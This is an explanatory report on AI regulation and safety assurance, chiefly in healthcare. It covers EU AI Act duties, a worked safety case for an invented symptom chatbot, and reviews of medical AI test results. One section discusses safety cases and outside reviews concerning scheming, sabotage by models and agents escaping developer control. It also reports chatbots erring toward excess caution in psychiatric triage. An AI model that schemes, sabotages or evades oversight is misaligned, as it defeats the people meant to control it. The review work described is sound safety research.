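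The education uses listed in Annex III include deciding who gets into a school, evaluating what pupils have learned, and watching for cheating in tests. An AI tutor that only explains algebra may fall outside the list, but one that evaluates pupils and uses the results to steer their learning is probably covered, because the law specifically mentions that purpose.

Annex III also covers AI meant to be a safety component in managing and operating the electricity supply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the definition of a safety component to exclude AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or better performance, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Software that schedules maintenance to save money could therefore fall outside the definition, while an AI adviser meant to prevent dangerous equipment failures probably wouldn't.

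The AI's role can also affect its legal category under the EU AI Act. An Annex III use may escape the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk and only does a narrow procedural task, prepares for a human assessment or improves work a person has finished. Polishing the wording of a teacher's completed feedback might qualify, but marking the exam wouldn't. The exemption doesn't cover AI that profiles individuals. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons and register the system.

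Medical AI is mostly classed as high-risk through product law. It is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess it. Much diagnostic software needs such an assessment.

This could change, because the European Commission has proposed moving medical devices to another part of the AI Act, where most of the high-risk duties would no longer apply to them directly. The German Medical Association (2026) wants the proposal dropped unless device law adopts the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its duties for deployers. According to a Council of the EU progress report, the European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027. Team-NB, an association of the bodies that assess devices, points out that the requirements still apply directly until the law changes.

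| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| Most bans, and the duty to support staff's understanding of AI | In force since 2 February 2025 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, including education and electricity | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI under product law, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Other high-risk systems that reach the market before the rules start to apply to them stay exempt until someone significantly changes their design. This gives companies a reason to launch early. The exemption may not last long for a product built on a frontier model, since replacing the model could count as such a change.

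### Providers, deployers and how one becomes the other

Under the AI Act, the provider is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. This is often a different company from the one that trained the model. If AI Consult were in the EU, Penda would be both its provider and its deployer, while OpenAI would supply the model and have separate duties.

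A provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, write technical documentation and instructions, design the system so that people can oversee it, and have it assessed before launch. After launch, the provider must monitor the system and correct faults. The deployer must follow the instructions, monitor the system in use, keep its logs, report serious incidents, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The law requires providers to design systems so that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, but it doesn't set a minimum review time or a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

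A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A school that starts using a general chatbot to mark its entrance exam could become a provider without writing any code.

Such a school would know little about how the chatbot works, so the European Union's 2026 amendments require the original provider to supply enough technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give targeted access for testing. These duties don't apply if the original provider has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A ban like Google's on clinical use might count as such a statement. If so, a clinic that ignored it would have all the duties of a provider but no right to the information it needs to fulfil them.

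### Who would answer for AI Consult

Suppose a clinic network in the EU built and ran its own version of AI Consult. EU medical device law is lighter for some devices that a health institution makes only for its own use, so the network's lawyers would first have to find out which rules apply. The table covers the case where the tool is high-risk and needs an outside assessment. The posts listed in it are suggestions, but every task should have a named owner before the tool is used with patients.

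| Task | Who is responsible | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose the model's known weaknesses and warn of changes | Model developer | A written agreement with the network should specify what it will disclose and how much notice it will give |
| Choose the model, write its instructions and keep the technical documentation | Network's technical lead | A change of model requires new tests |
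| Assess the tool before launch | Outside assessment body | It must not depend on the launch going ahead |
| Approve the tool for use with patients | Medical director | The technical lead must not be able to overrule a refusal |
| Decide what triggers a red or yellow warning | Medical director, with clinicians | Too many red warnings teach people to ignore them |
| Train clinicians and protect time for review | Clinic manager | Training includes examples of convincing but wrong advice |
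| Tell patients that the clinic uses AI | Clinic manager | The clinician answers questions during the visit |
| Diagnose and treat the patient | Clinician | The clinician can reject any advice, but doesn't answer for software faults that a competent person couldn't have noticed |
| Count missed errors and wrongly ignored warnings | Quality team | It reports to the medical director, not to the technical lead |
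| Report serious harm to the regulator and the model developer | Medical director | Staff can report a suspicion without proving the cause |
| Switch the tool off | Clinic manager for one clinic; medical director for all of them | Clinicians know how to work without it |
| Check that the network obeys the law | Regulator | It can demand records and order the network to withdraw the tool |

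## Building the safety argument and deciding how much evidence is enough

A medical director approving an AI tool needs to know how dangerous it could be and the reasons for believing that estimate. Engineers write this reasoning down in a safety case. They describe the system and its setting, list the hazards, set an acceptable level of risk, choose controls, gather evidence, state what risk remains and name the person who accepts it. Our example is Use A from the earlier comparison, a symptom chatbot for the public. The chatbot and all the figures given for it here are invented. Its benefit would disappear if it severely harmed more than 400 of every million users in a year.

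### Describing the chatbot and its hazards

The description must be exact enough for someone else to tell whether a later version is still the same system. For the chatbot, it would give the model version, its instructions and filters, whether it can read medical records, and who uses it, such as adults in a country where ambulances are free. The same chatbot could be more dangerous where an ambulance costs a month's wages, because people might ignore correct advice to call one.

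To find hazards, the team can go through a typical conversation step by step and ask what would happen if information were missing, wrong, late or misunderstood. For example, a user might leave out a symptom or think that "see a doctor soon" means next month. The team records each hazard in a hazard log, along with its causes, its consequences and the person who has to deal with it. The team keeps updating the log for as long as anyone uses the chatbot, because new hazards will turn up.

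Somebody then has to decide how much harm is acceptable. Suppose the company sets a limit of 200 severe harms per million users a year, half the level at which the benefit disappears. That is still a lot of people, and the company shouldn't choose the number alone. Feakins and colleagues write that in safety engineering, regulators, users and developers all need to decide how much risk they will tolerate. The team can then divide the limit among the hazards, so that each control has a target to meet.

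| Hazard | How it could cause severe harm | Main control | Limit per million users a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed emergency | Treatment comes too late | A separate check for warning symptoms before the chatbot answers | 100 |
| Wrong advice about a drug | Poisoning, or a dangerous combination | A filter blocks doses and sends users to a pharmacist | 50 |
| Harmful reply to someone in despair | Self-harm | The app stops giving ordinary advice and offers a crisis line | 20 |
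| False alarm | An unnecessary procedure | Physicians review a sample of urgent advice | 10 |
| Hazards nobody has thought of | Unknown | Gradual launch, and an easy way to report harm | 20 |

British safety regulation also expects the owner of a risk to make it "as low as reasonably practicable". The owner has to keep reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. If a $50,000 change to the chatbot would prevent ten severe injuries a year, the company should make it even if the chatbot is already within its limit.

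The best control removes a hazard. If the chatbot never gives doses, it can't give a wrong one. The team can't remove missed emergencies this way, but the separate check makes them rarer. Telling every user which new symptoms mean they should go to hospital makes a mistake less harmful, because some people will realise in time that the advice no longer fits.

Controls can create new hazards. Feakins and colleagues mention training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which reduces harmful answers but can make the model more likely to tell users what they want to hear (sycophancy). A frightened person with chest pain may want to hear that it's only indigestion. The team should add this hazard to the log and test for it.

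### How many clean tests it takes

Suppose a system fails at a rate p and the team runs n independent tests. The chance that every test comes out clean is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians usually set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For a small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n, which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, a run with no failures would happen less than one time in 20.

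| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 60 | 1 in 20 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The chatbot's overall limit is 1 in 5,000, so showing that it meets the limit would take 15,000 tests without a failure, each representing everything one user asks in a year. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000. If a physician needs two minutes to judge each test, judging all 300,000 would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. An AI grader would be much faster, but if it missed half of the failures, finding none in n tests would only support an upper bound of 6/n instead of 3/n.

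A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the team would need about 475,000 tests to show the same thing. The team must also choose the number of tests in advance, because a team that keeps testing until the results look good will too often pass a system that is too dangerous.

The team can often create the dangerous situation in a test instead of waiting for it to come up. Suppose 1 in 100 users describes a real emergency in a year, and being wrongly told to wait severely harms one in five of those who are. A million users would then have 10,000 emergencies, and a chatbot that missed them all would severely harm 2,000 people. To stay within its limit of 100, the chatbot may miss no more than 5% of emergencies. The team can show this with only 60 tests if every test is an emergency and the chatbot misses none.

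A 60-case test that allows no mistakes would often fail a good chatbot, though. A chatbot that misses 2% of emergencies is well within the limit, yet it has only a 30% chance of passing. A larger test can allow for some mistakes. With 400 cases and up to 12 misses allowed, a chatbot that misses 5% would pass less than one time in 20, while one that misses 2% would pass about 94% of the time.

This approach needs far fewer tests, but its conclusion depends on two assumptions about users. If half of the people wrongly told to wait suffered severe harm, instead of one in five, a chatbot that missed 5% of emergencies would severely harm 250 people, which is more than the limit for all hazards together. The team also needs evidence for these assumptions, which it can't get by testing the model.

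### Why real tests prove less than the formula suggests

The formula assumes that test cases are a random sample of real ones, but cases written for a test are often clearer than what a patient would type. Suppose the chatbot misses 2% of emergencies that users describe clearly and 20% of those they describe vaguely. If 30% of real descriptions are vague, the true miss rate is 7.4%, which is over the limit. A test with only clear cases would show a miss rate of about 2%, however many cases it had.

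Failures on similar tests also tend to be correlated. Mount Sinai's 960 answers from ChatGPT Health came from 16 versions of each of 60 cases. Varying the cases helps show which details change an answer, but a model that gets one version wrong will probably get many of the others wrong too. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of versions of each case and ρ is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of 0.5, 960 answers provide only about as much information as 113 independent ones. Even if all 960 were right, the upper bound on the error rate would be 2.7%, rather than the 0.3% it would be if the answers were independent.

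Adding another kind of evidence doesn't always help. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) notes that diverse evidence need not be independent. A bad answer could pass a benchmark, a panel of physicians and an AI grader if all three relied on the same outdated guideline. The paper's method also doesn't count evidence from one deployment towards another. This rule is strict, but it's a sensible starting point for a company that wants to launch its chatbot in a second country.

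Model updates cause a different problem, because test results apply only to the version tested. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that many applications depend on a model that another company maintains and can change without notice. If the supplier replaced the model every three months, a team that wanted 300,000 tests of each version would need 20 physicians working full time to keep up. The team would do better to run a smaller set of tests on each new version and ask the supplier to keep old versions available. Some of the tests should be new each time, in case somebody has tuned the model to the old ones.

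### When current practice is the better standard

Sometimes nobody can defend a particular limit, or even say what a correct answer would be. In such cases, Lee and colleagues, mostly at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, recommend showing that the AI is no worse than an accepted alternative. Their example is a pilot system for evaluating bids for government contracts. Two people normally score each bid separately, and there is no correct score to check their scores against. In the pilot, GPT-4o replaced one of them. On 200 synthetic bids, the inconsistency averaged 3.0% between two humans and 2.8% between a human and the AI. Lee and colleagues concluded that the new process was no worse.

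The evidence is weaker than it looks. If the percentages are shares of the 200 bids, the difference is less than half a bid. Two reviewers can also agree and both be wrong. The separate acceptance threshold was 5%, so a process noticeably less consistent than the human one could have met it.

The company should again compare the chatbot with what the same people would do without it. Comparing it only with waiting until morning would exaggerate the benefit, while comparing it with an excellent emergency physician might lead the company to reject something useful to people who can't reach one at night. The company should find out what people do when they don't have the chatbot and report the results for each group, because the chatbot could help those who would have waited and harm those who would have phoned a nurse.

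Comparing the AI with current practice is the better standard when that practice would continue without the AI and people can measure how often it fails. The comparison works less well when the AI could fail in a new way, such as through a bad update that affects every user at once. The company then also needs an absolute limit on that kind of failure. Some industrial controls, which must fail extremely rarely, need an absolute limit too.

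Comparisons also need a lot of data when the harm is rare. Suppose nurses and the chatbot both miss 5% of emergencies, and the company wants to show that the chatbot is less than two percentage points worse. It would need about 1,500 cases for each to have an 80% chance of showing this with 95% confidence. But if severe harm happens to 1 in 10,000 people with or without the chatbot, showing that the chatbot doesn't double the rate would take about 124,000 people in each group.

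Companies should be especially careful when comparing a new version with the previous one. The pattern that Lee and colleagues propose for updates includes showing no statistically significant loss of safety. A small test can easily miss a real loss, and small losses add up. For example, five updates that each add one percentage point would raise a chatbot's miss rate from 2% to 7%. The company can prevent this by holding every version to the original limit.

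### A short safety case for the chatbot

Many safety cases consist of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a true-or-false statement, the evidence is facts that others can check, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. The chatbot's main claim might be: "For the next six months, version 3, used by adults in this country through the company's own app, will severely harm people at a rate of no more than 200 per million users a year." More specific claims would support it.

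| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot misses fewer than 5% of emergencies | At this rate, missed emergencies severely harm at most 100 people per million users a year | 400 emergencies adapted from recent calls to a nurse line, with three physicians judging each answer; no more than 12 misses |
| The assumptions about users are right | The team needs them to turn a miss rate into a harm rate | Nurse-line records, and follow-up calls to people in a small trial |
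| The chatbot gives no drug doses | A filter outside the model blocks them, even if the model makes a mistake | Several thousand attempts to get past the filter |
| Users act on urgent advice | A correct answer doesn't help someone who ignores it | A record of what people in the trial did next |
| A bad update can't reach everyone at once | New versions go to 1% of users first, and staff can restore the old one within an hour | A rehearsal |

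If the team is 95% sure of each of these five claims, the chance that all five are true could be as low as 75%. The team may therefore need stronger evidence for each claim than it first expected. The table also has no claim about people in despair, false alarms or dangerous combinations of drugs. A real case would cover every hazard in the log.

The team should also look for defeaters, doubts that would overturn the argument if correct. For example, people who phone a nurse may describe their symptoms better than people typing to a chatbot at night. The team could respond by collecting new cases, making a weaker claim or counting the doubt as part of the remaining risk.

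Suppose the chatbot misses 8 of the 400 emergencies, or 2%. The best estimate is then 40 severe harms per million users a year from missed emergencies. If the other hazards add 60, the remaining risk is 100 per million. Someone with the authority to refuse, such as the company's chief medical officer, has to accept this risk in writing. The case should also list what would reopen the decision, such as a new model, a new group of users or a cluster of injuries found by monitoring after release.

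Approval of a safety case means little if the person signing doesn't understand it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that this is a growing danger as companies hurry and use AI to write their documents. They propose testing whether decision-makers can explain the case, reason from it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. They designed such tests for a fictional robot maker but haven't yet tried them out. A board could start by asking the chief medical officer what would happen to the harm rate if the emergency check stopped working for a day.

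### The dispute over method

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI developers borrowed safety cases from older industries but left out much of the method. Engineers in those industries start a safety case when they start designing the system, and keep it up to date until they retire the system. Safety cases for frontier AI focus on release. In effect, the developer tests a finished model and argues that it is safe because nobody found anything badly wrong. Aircraft engine makers also test their products, for instance against bird strikes, but an engine is safe mainly because of decisions its designers made throughout development.

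For a frontier model, such decisions include what material about weapons to leave out of the training data. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that some work on AI discusses earlier and later stages, but find the discussion too brief. They worry about "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves whatever the company wants to do. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher they cite, thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues answer that a good safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

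Google DeepMind has published an unusually explicit safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerns scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it understood its own situation and could hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans. The company's tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do this.

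Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week for three months on DeepMind's scheming inability safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that the case set no quantitative targets for reducing risk and didn't summarize the risk that remained. DeepMind hadn't defined severe harm in the case or said exactly which system it covered. "Internal deployment" could have meant use within DeepMind or throughout Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The case was meant to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months, but DeepMind didn't tie this limit to anything measurable.

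The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires great stealth. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. The loss required no stealth because the firm's ordinary controls failed. A company that deploys a symptom chatbot should probably worry more about a mistake like this than about scheming.

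Developers can fairly reply that open companies are easier to criticize. The reviewers praised DeepMind for its clear argument and for releasing its tests. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or written it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for deployment decisions. DeepMind has also written that society, not the company, should decide what counts as severe harm. Anthropic described its first report on sabotage by its models, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), as practice for possible future obligations. The report calls the risk "very low, but not fully negligible", and Anthropic published it with an internal review and an independent one.

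Numerical estimates can also look more precise than they are. There is no record of catastrophes caused by scheming AI from which to calculate a rate. The reviewers of DeepMind's case themselves avoided quantifying the strength of its evidence, because the estimates would have been highly subjective. That is a good reason to omit numbers from a safety case about scheming, but not from one about a symptom chatbot, since medical emergencies are common enough to count. Even for scheming, a company could set a target before it knows how to measure progress. Whoever accepts the risk would then know that nobody has shown that the system meets the target.

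Lee and colleagues offer reusable templates as a remedy. They reviewed 112 studies and found that many compared an AI with an alternative without setting a clear threshold. The studies were inconsistent in reporting the quality of their evidence, and at most about 10% connected claims to monitoring after launch. The templates require users to name the threshold or comparator, give criteria for the quality of evidence, and list the changes that require a new assessment. This might have prevented several of the omissions in DeepMind's case. But a company can still fill in a template with weak evidence, as the example of the government bids shows.

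Templates also can't give a deployer information that only the developer has. A hospital using another organization's model, for example, doesn't know how the model was trained, so it can't write that part of the safety case. Developers don't currently supply a safety case for the model that customers could use as one component of their own, but Barrett and colleagues' paper on understanding recommends that they do.

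### What reviews of a company can and can't show

Outside reviewers have begun to examine developers' claims about catastrophic risk. METR is an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also gave it a revised version, which METR reviewed separately. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of catastrophe from AI that automates research and development. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the danger that such agents could escape their developers' control.

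These reviews can help a hospital, partly because METR saw confidential material that a hospital probably couldn't get. But like developers' own safety tests, they don't cover how often a model misses a heart attack.

More company-level reviews are planned. In September 2026, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that includes independent audits and protections against unintended system access, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. They also agreed to set minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor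 model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The quality of the audits will depend on who does them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and could profit from stricter rules about who may do this work, but the question is a good one because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor may prefer one that is easy to satisfy.

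| Question | Where a deployer can look for the answer |
|---|---|
| Could the model sabotage its users' work? | An outside review of the developer |
| Does the developer follow its own safety rules? | An audit of the company |
| Does the chatbot miss emergencies among these users? | Tests with cases from the same setting |
| Do people act on its advice? | A trial with real users |
| Do human reviewers catch its mistakes? | Planted errors under normal working conditions |
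| Has an update made it more dangerous? | New tests, and monitoring after release |

If a supplier offers an audit as proof of safety, the hospital should ask which version of the model the auditors examined, what they tested and what the company didn't let them see. An audit of last year's model may provide little evidence about the one the hospital is buying.

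## Health: evidence from tests, trials and consumer use

AI models diagnose difficult written cases more accurately than general physicians do, and clinicians in Nairobi made fewer errors when an AI tool checked their work. But a randomised trial of that tool found no significant difference in how often patients' treatment failed. A model can do very well on cases and still change little for patients, so it matters how closely each kind of evidence reflects real care.

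### Simulated patients

In October 2026, *Science* published Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO, the software that has one language model play a panel of five doctors. Microsoft tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each of which Nori and colleagues had turned into a conversation. A second language model, the Gatekeeper, holds the patient's file and reveals a finding only when the doctor or AI being tested asks a question or orders a test. The doctor or AI decides when to stop and give a diagnosis.

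Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) also announced results on more typical cases from emergency departments.

| Cases | MAI-DxO correct | Physicians correct |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult journal cases, physicians without references | 83% | 22% |
| The same cases, physicians with textbooks and web searches | 83% | 36% |
| Emergency department cases | 80% | 47% |

The figure for physicians without references comes from a Korean news report, 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out that Microsoft's first comparison, in 2025, had banned physicians from using search engines, textbooks or colleagues. No hospital would impose that rule, and it accounted for part of MAI-DxO's original lead. Access to ordinary references closes nearly a quarter of the gap, but MAI-DxO still has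 a large lead.

The physicians were also all generalists. *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, notes that in practice a hospital would send such cases to specialists or a team. It also says that MAI-DxO did best with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so a hospital buying the software would need to know which model it was running on.

A simulation like this can show that an AI can reach a difficult diagnosis when it has the necessary facts, but not whether it would get those facts from a frightened patient who forgets to mention a drug. Journals also choose cases because they are unusual, so the 304 cases barely test whether the AI can recognise when a patient has nothing serious. The emergency cases are a better guide to everyday work, and the physicians came closer to the AI's performance on those.

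Arya Rao and colleagues at Harvard tested language models at several stages of a case. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that the models were much better at the final diagnosis than at the differential diagnosis, the list of diseases that could explain the symptoms so far. Clinicians use that list to choose tests, and they often have to start treatment before they can narrow it to one disease.

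Microsoft has arranged to study MAI-DxO with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Until its results are available, the existing evidence supports using the software as a second opinion on hard cases much more strongly than letting it run an emergency department.

### OpenAI's own tests

OpenAI tests its models on questions closer to the ones people ask. Its benchmark HealthBench Professional, published in 2026, uses real conversations between clinicians and a chatbot, and scores the answers against criteria written by physicians. The results aren't independent evidence, because the company that sells the model also chose the conversations and the criteria.

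OpenAI has also reported that physicians reviewed about 6,900 conversations and rated 99.6% of the answers safe and accurate. The other 0.4% is about 28 conversations. Allowing for chance, the true rate for similar conversations is probably between 0.3% and 0.6%.

Every day, 40 million people ask ChatGPT about health care. If each got one answer and the same rate applied, about 160,000 people a day would get an answer that physicians wouldn't call safe and accurate. Most would probably come to no harm, since an answer can be wrong about something unimportant. The public's questions may be easier or harder than the reviewed ones.

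A model can also score well on average while failing often in the cases that matter most. Suppose one in 100 of the reviewed conversations, or 69, concerned an emergency. The model could have failed in 28 of those (41%) and still have scored 99.6% overall. I don't know of any reason to think it did, but the overall score doesn't rule it out. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the score for emergencies separately, with the number of cases.

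### An independent test of harm

The NOHARM benchmark tests directly for advice that could hurt someone. To build it, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (*First, do NOHARM*, 2025) started with real questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had emailed to specialists. They altered the details to protect patients and kept 100 cases from ten specialties. They then wrote ten variants of each case, changing details that shouldn't affect the advice, for a total of 1,100 tasks including the originals.

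For each case, the researchers listed the actions a doctor might plausibly take, 4,249 in all. Three physicians rated how much good or harm each action would do. An AI makes an error of commission if it recommends a harmful action, and an error of omission if it leaves out a necessary one. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

In the 2026 version of the study, 20 language models and four clinical tools gave advice that could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The clinical tools, which look up guidelines and medical articles before answering, had the lowest rates. In one case, a woman with advanced skin cancer had a dangerous reaction to an infusion and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro called it reasonable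 to try the infusion again cautiously.

That example is an error of commission, but omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Omissions are a problem for a hospital that relies on human review, because a reviewer can see a wrong drug on the page but has to know what should be there to notice a missing blood test. A checklist for each common condition might therefore help more than telling reviewers to read carefully.

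Some omissions may be less serious than they look. An automatic grader compared each answer with the list, and it often counted an action as missing if the AI had implied it without stating it. The grader wasn't simply unreliable, since it agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. But the rates describe what could happen if a doctor followed the advice as a complete plan, not how often patients were injured.

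The 1,100 tasks also provide less information than 1,100 independent cases would, because variants of one case tend to get similar results. Wu and colleagues report correlations of 0.5 to 0.85 between those results. Under the formula for repeated versions of a case, the benchmark is equivalent to roughly 115 to 185 independent cases. That is enough to distinguish a good system from a poor one, but not two good systems that differ by a percentage point.

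Wu and colleagues also scored a "do nothing" response, which had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. Every model did better, and the best reduced the figure by more than 90%. This comparison is a fair reply to people who judge AI against perfection, but a comparison with doctors working without AI is more useful, because that is the care patients would otherwise receive.

In a randomised study, 101 American generalist physicians each wrote plans for six cases: two with ordinary references, two with GPT-5.4 available, and two with any resource they liked. The plans were better when AI was available, but they still scored below those of many AI systems working alone.

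One reason is that physicians made little use of the assistant. Only 72 of the 101 sent it any message, and those who did averaged fewer than two exchanges per case. They also left out many of its appropriate suggestions. If they had added everything it recommended to their own plans, the combined plans would have beaten both the physicians and GPT-5.4 as they had used it. The physicians evidently knew things that GPT-5.4 missed. A hospital could try to get the benefit of both by showing doctors which of the AI's suggestions are missing from their plan and asking them to accept or reject each one.

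A second AI can also review the first one's advice. Teams of models from different companies did better than models reviewing their own work, provided that the final reviewer was a strong model. Adding a weak final reviewer could make the advice worse.

### Advice to the public

The best-known evidence about consumer chatbots is Mount Sinai's test of ChatGPT Health, in which the chatbot underrated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. The full paper, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), shows that this figure has a narrow basis.

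The researchers collected 960 answers, but only 64 came from cases in which going to an emergency department was the only correct advice. Those 64 came from four written cases about two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). ChatGPT Health underrated the urgency in 33 of the 64, and 28 of those 33 were about asthma. It never underrated the urgency in another 128 answers about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and torn aortas.

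The chatbot recognised textbook emergencies but did badly when the danger lay in how the illness was developing. In the asthma case, it identified an early sign of respiratory failure but then dismissed it, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. This error is worrying, but results from two conditions can't establish an error rate for all emergencies.

The researchers also found that the banner directing people to a crisis line appeared inconsistently. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, it appeared in all 16 answers when the message contained only his symptoms, but in none of the 16 when the message also contained normal laboratory results, which had no bearing on how much danger he was in. In ten of 14 such cases, the banner never appeared. A developer can test this kind of control thoroughly and cheaply, so there is little excuse for the inconsistency.

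#### Did the format cause the errors?

The Mount Sinai researchers told ChatGPT Health to choose one of four urgency levels and not to ask questions. People don't normally use a chatbot this way. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues gave the same 60 cases to six general models and varied the format. They couldn't test ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in Australia.

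| Format of the question and answer | Emergencies underrated |
|---|---|
| Original wording, with a forced choice of level | 17% |
| Original wording, with a free answer | 35% |
| A patient's wording, with a free answer | 50% |
| A patient's wording, with a forced choice of level | 21% |

An earlier version of the paper argued that natural conversation restores the models' performance. The researchers withdrew that claim after the fuller replication didn't support it. On these four emergencies, the models' free-form answers looked worse than their forced-choice answers.

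Much of the difference comes from what counts as an error. Every free answer scored as too relaxed had advised care the same day, often with instructions to go to an emergency department if a certain sign appeared. The graders had to place this advice in one of the four levels, and chose "within 24 to 48 hours". Across all the cases, 60% of the free answers depended on something the patient still had to check or report. A test that stops after one message can't measure whether the patient would have done so.

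Physicians also disagree about the standard. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay in these cases. The physician who audited the replication didn't think an emergency department was the only defensible answer for the asthma patient. If that physician is right, most of the 52% would no longer count as errors.

The replication is a good reason not to quote 52% as the rate at which ChatGPT Health misses emergencies. But it doesn't show that the product is safe, because it tested different systems and didn't examine the crisis banner. It also didn't test whether people can use the conditional advice, such as "Go to hospital if your ketones are high", which is sensible for someone with a meter but useless to someone who doesn't know what ketones are.

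Two other tests produced lower rates.

| Test | AI tested | Serious cases underrated |
|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | ChatGPT Health | 33 of 64 (52%) |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues | Six general models | 17% to 50%, depending on format |
| Respiratory questions | ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 | 4, 8 and 11 of 50 (8%, 16% and 22%) |
| Psychiatric emergencies | 15 general chatbots | 23 of 415 (5.5%) |

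The respiratory figures come from *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*. The psychiatric figures come from *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026), which found that 97% of all the chatbots' errors were in the cautious direction. Too much caution also causes problems, including crowded emergency departments and users who learn to ignore warnings.

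These rates differ too much to average. They depend on the illness, the model, the format and the physicians who set the standard. None of the tests could show that a chatbot meets a limit like the one in the invented safety case, which allows at most 5% of emergencies to be missed. Even the psychiatric result is compatible with a true rate as high as 16%.

All four tests also used written cases, but in controlled studies cited by Ramaswamy and colleagues, real users left out symptoms and misapplied correct advice. A better test would let the chatbot ask questions, give it prepared answers, and then check what people understood they should do. A developer would then still need to follow real users to learn who went to hospital, who should have gone, and who went unnecessarily.

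### Live care in Nairobi

Penda Health's AI Consult has been tested in both a large study of clinicians' errors and a randomised trial with patients. Korom and colleagues found a fall in errors across 39,849 visits, which means that AI Consult prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. Clinicians also seemed to learn from it, as the share of visits in which their first entries set off a red warning fell from 45% to 35% during the study.

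But physicians judged these errors by reading the records, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write better records. A clinician who asked about allergies but didn't write it down would look worse than one who did both, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance.

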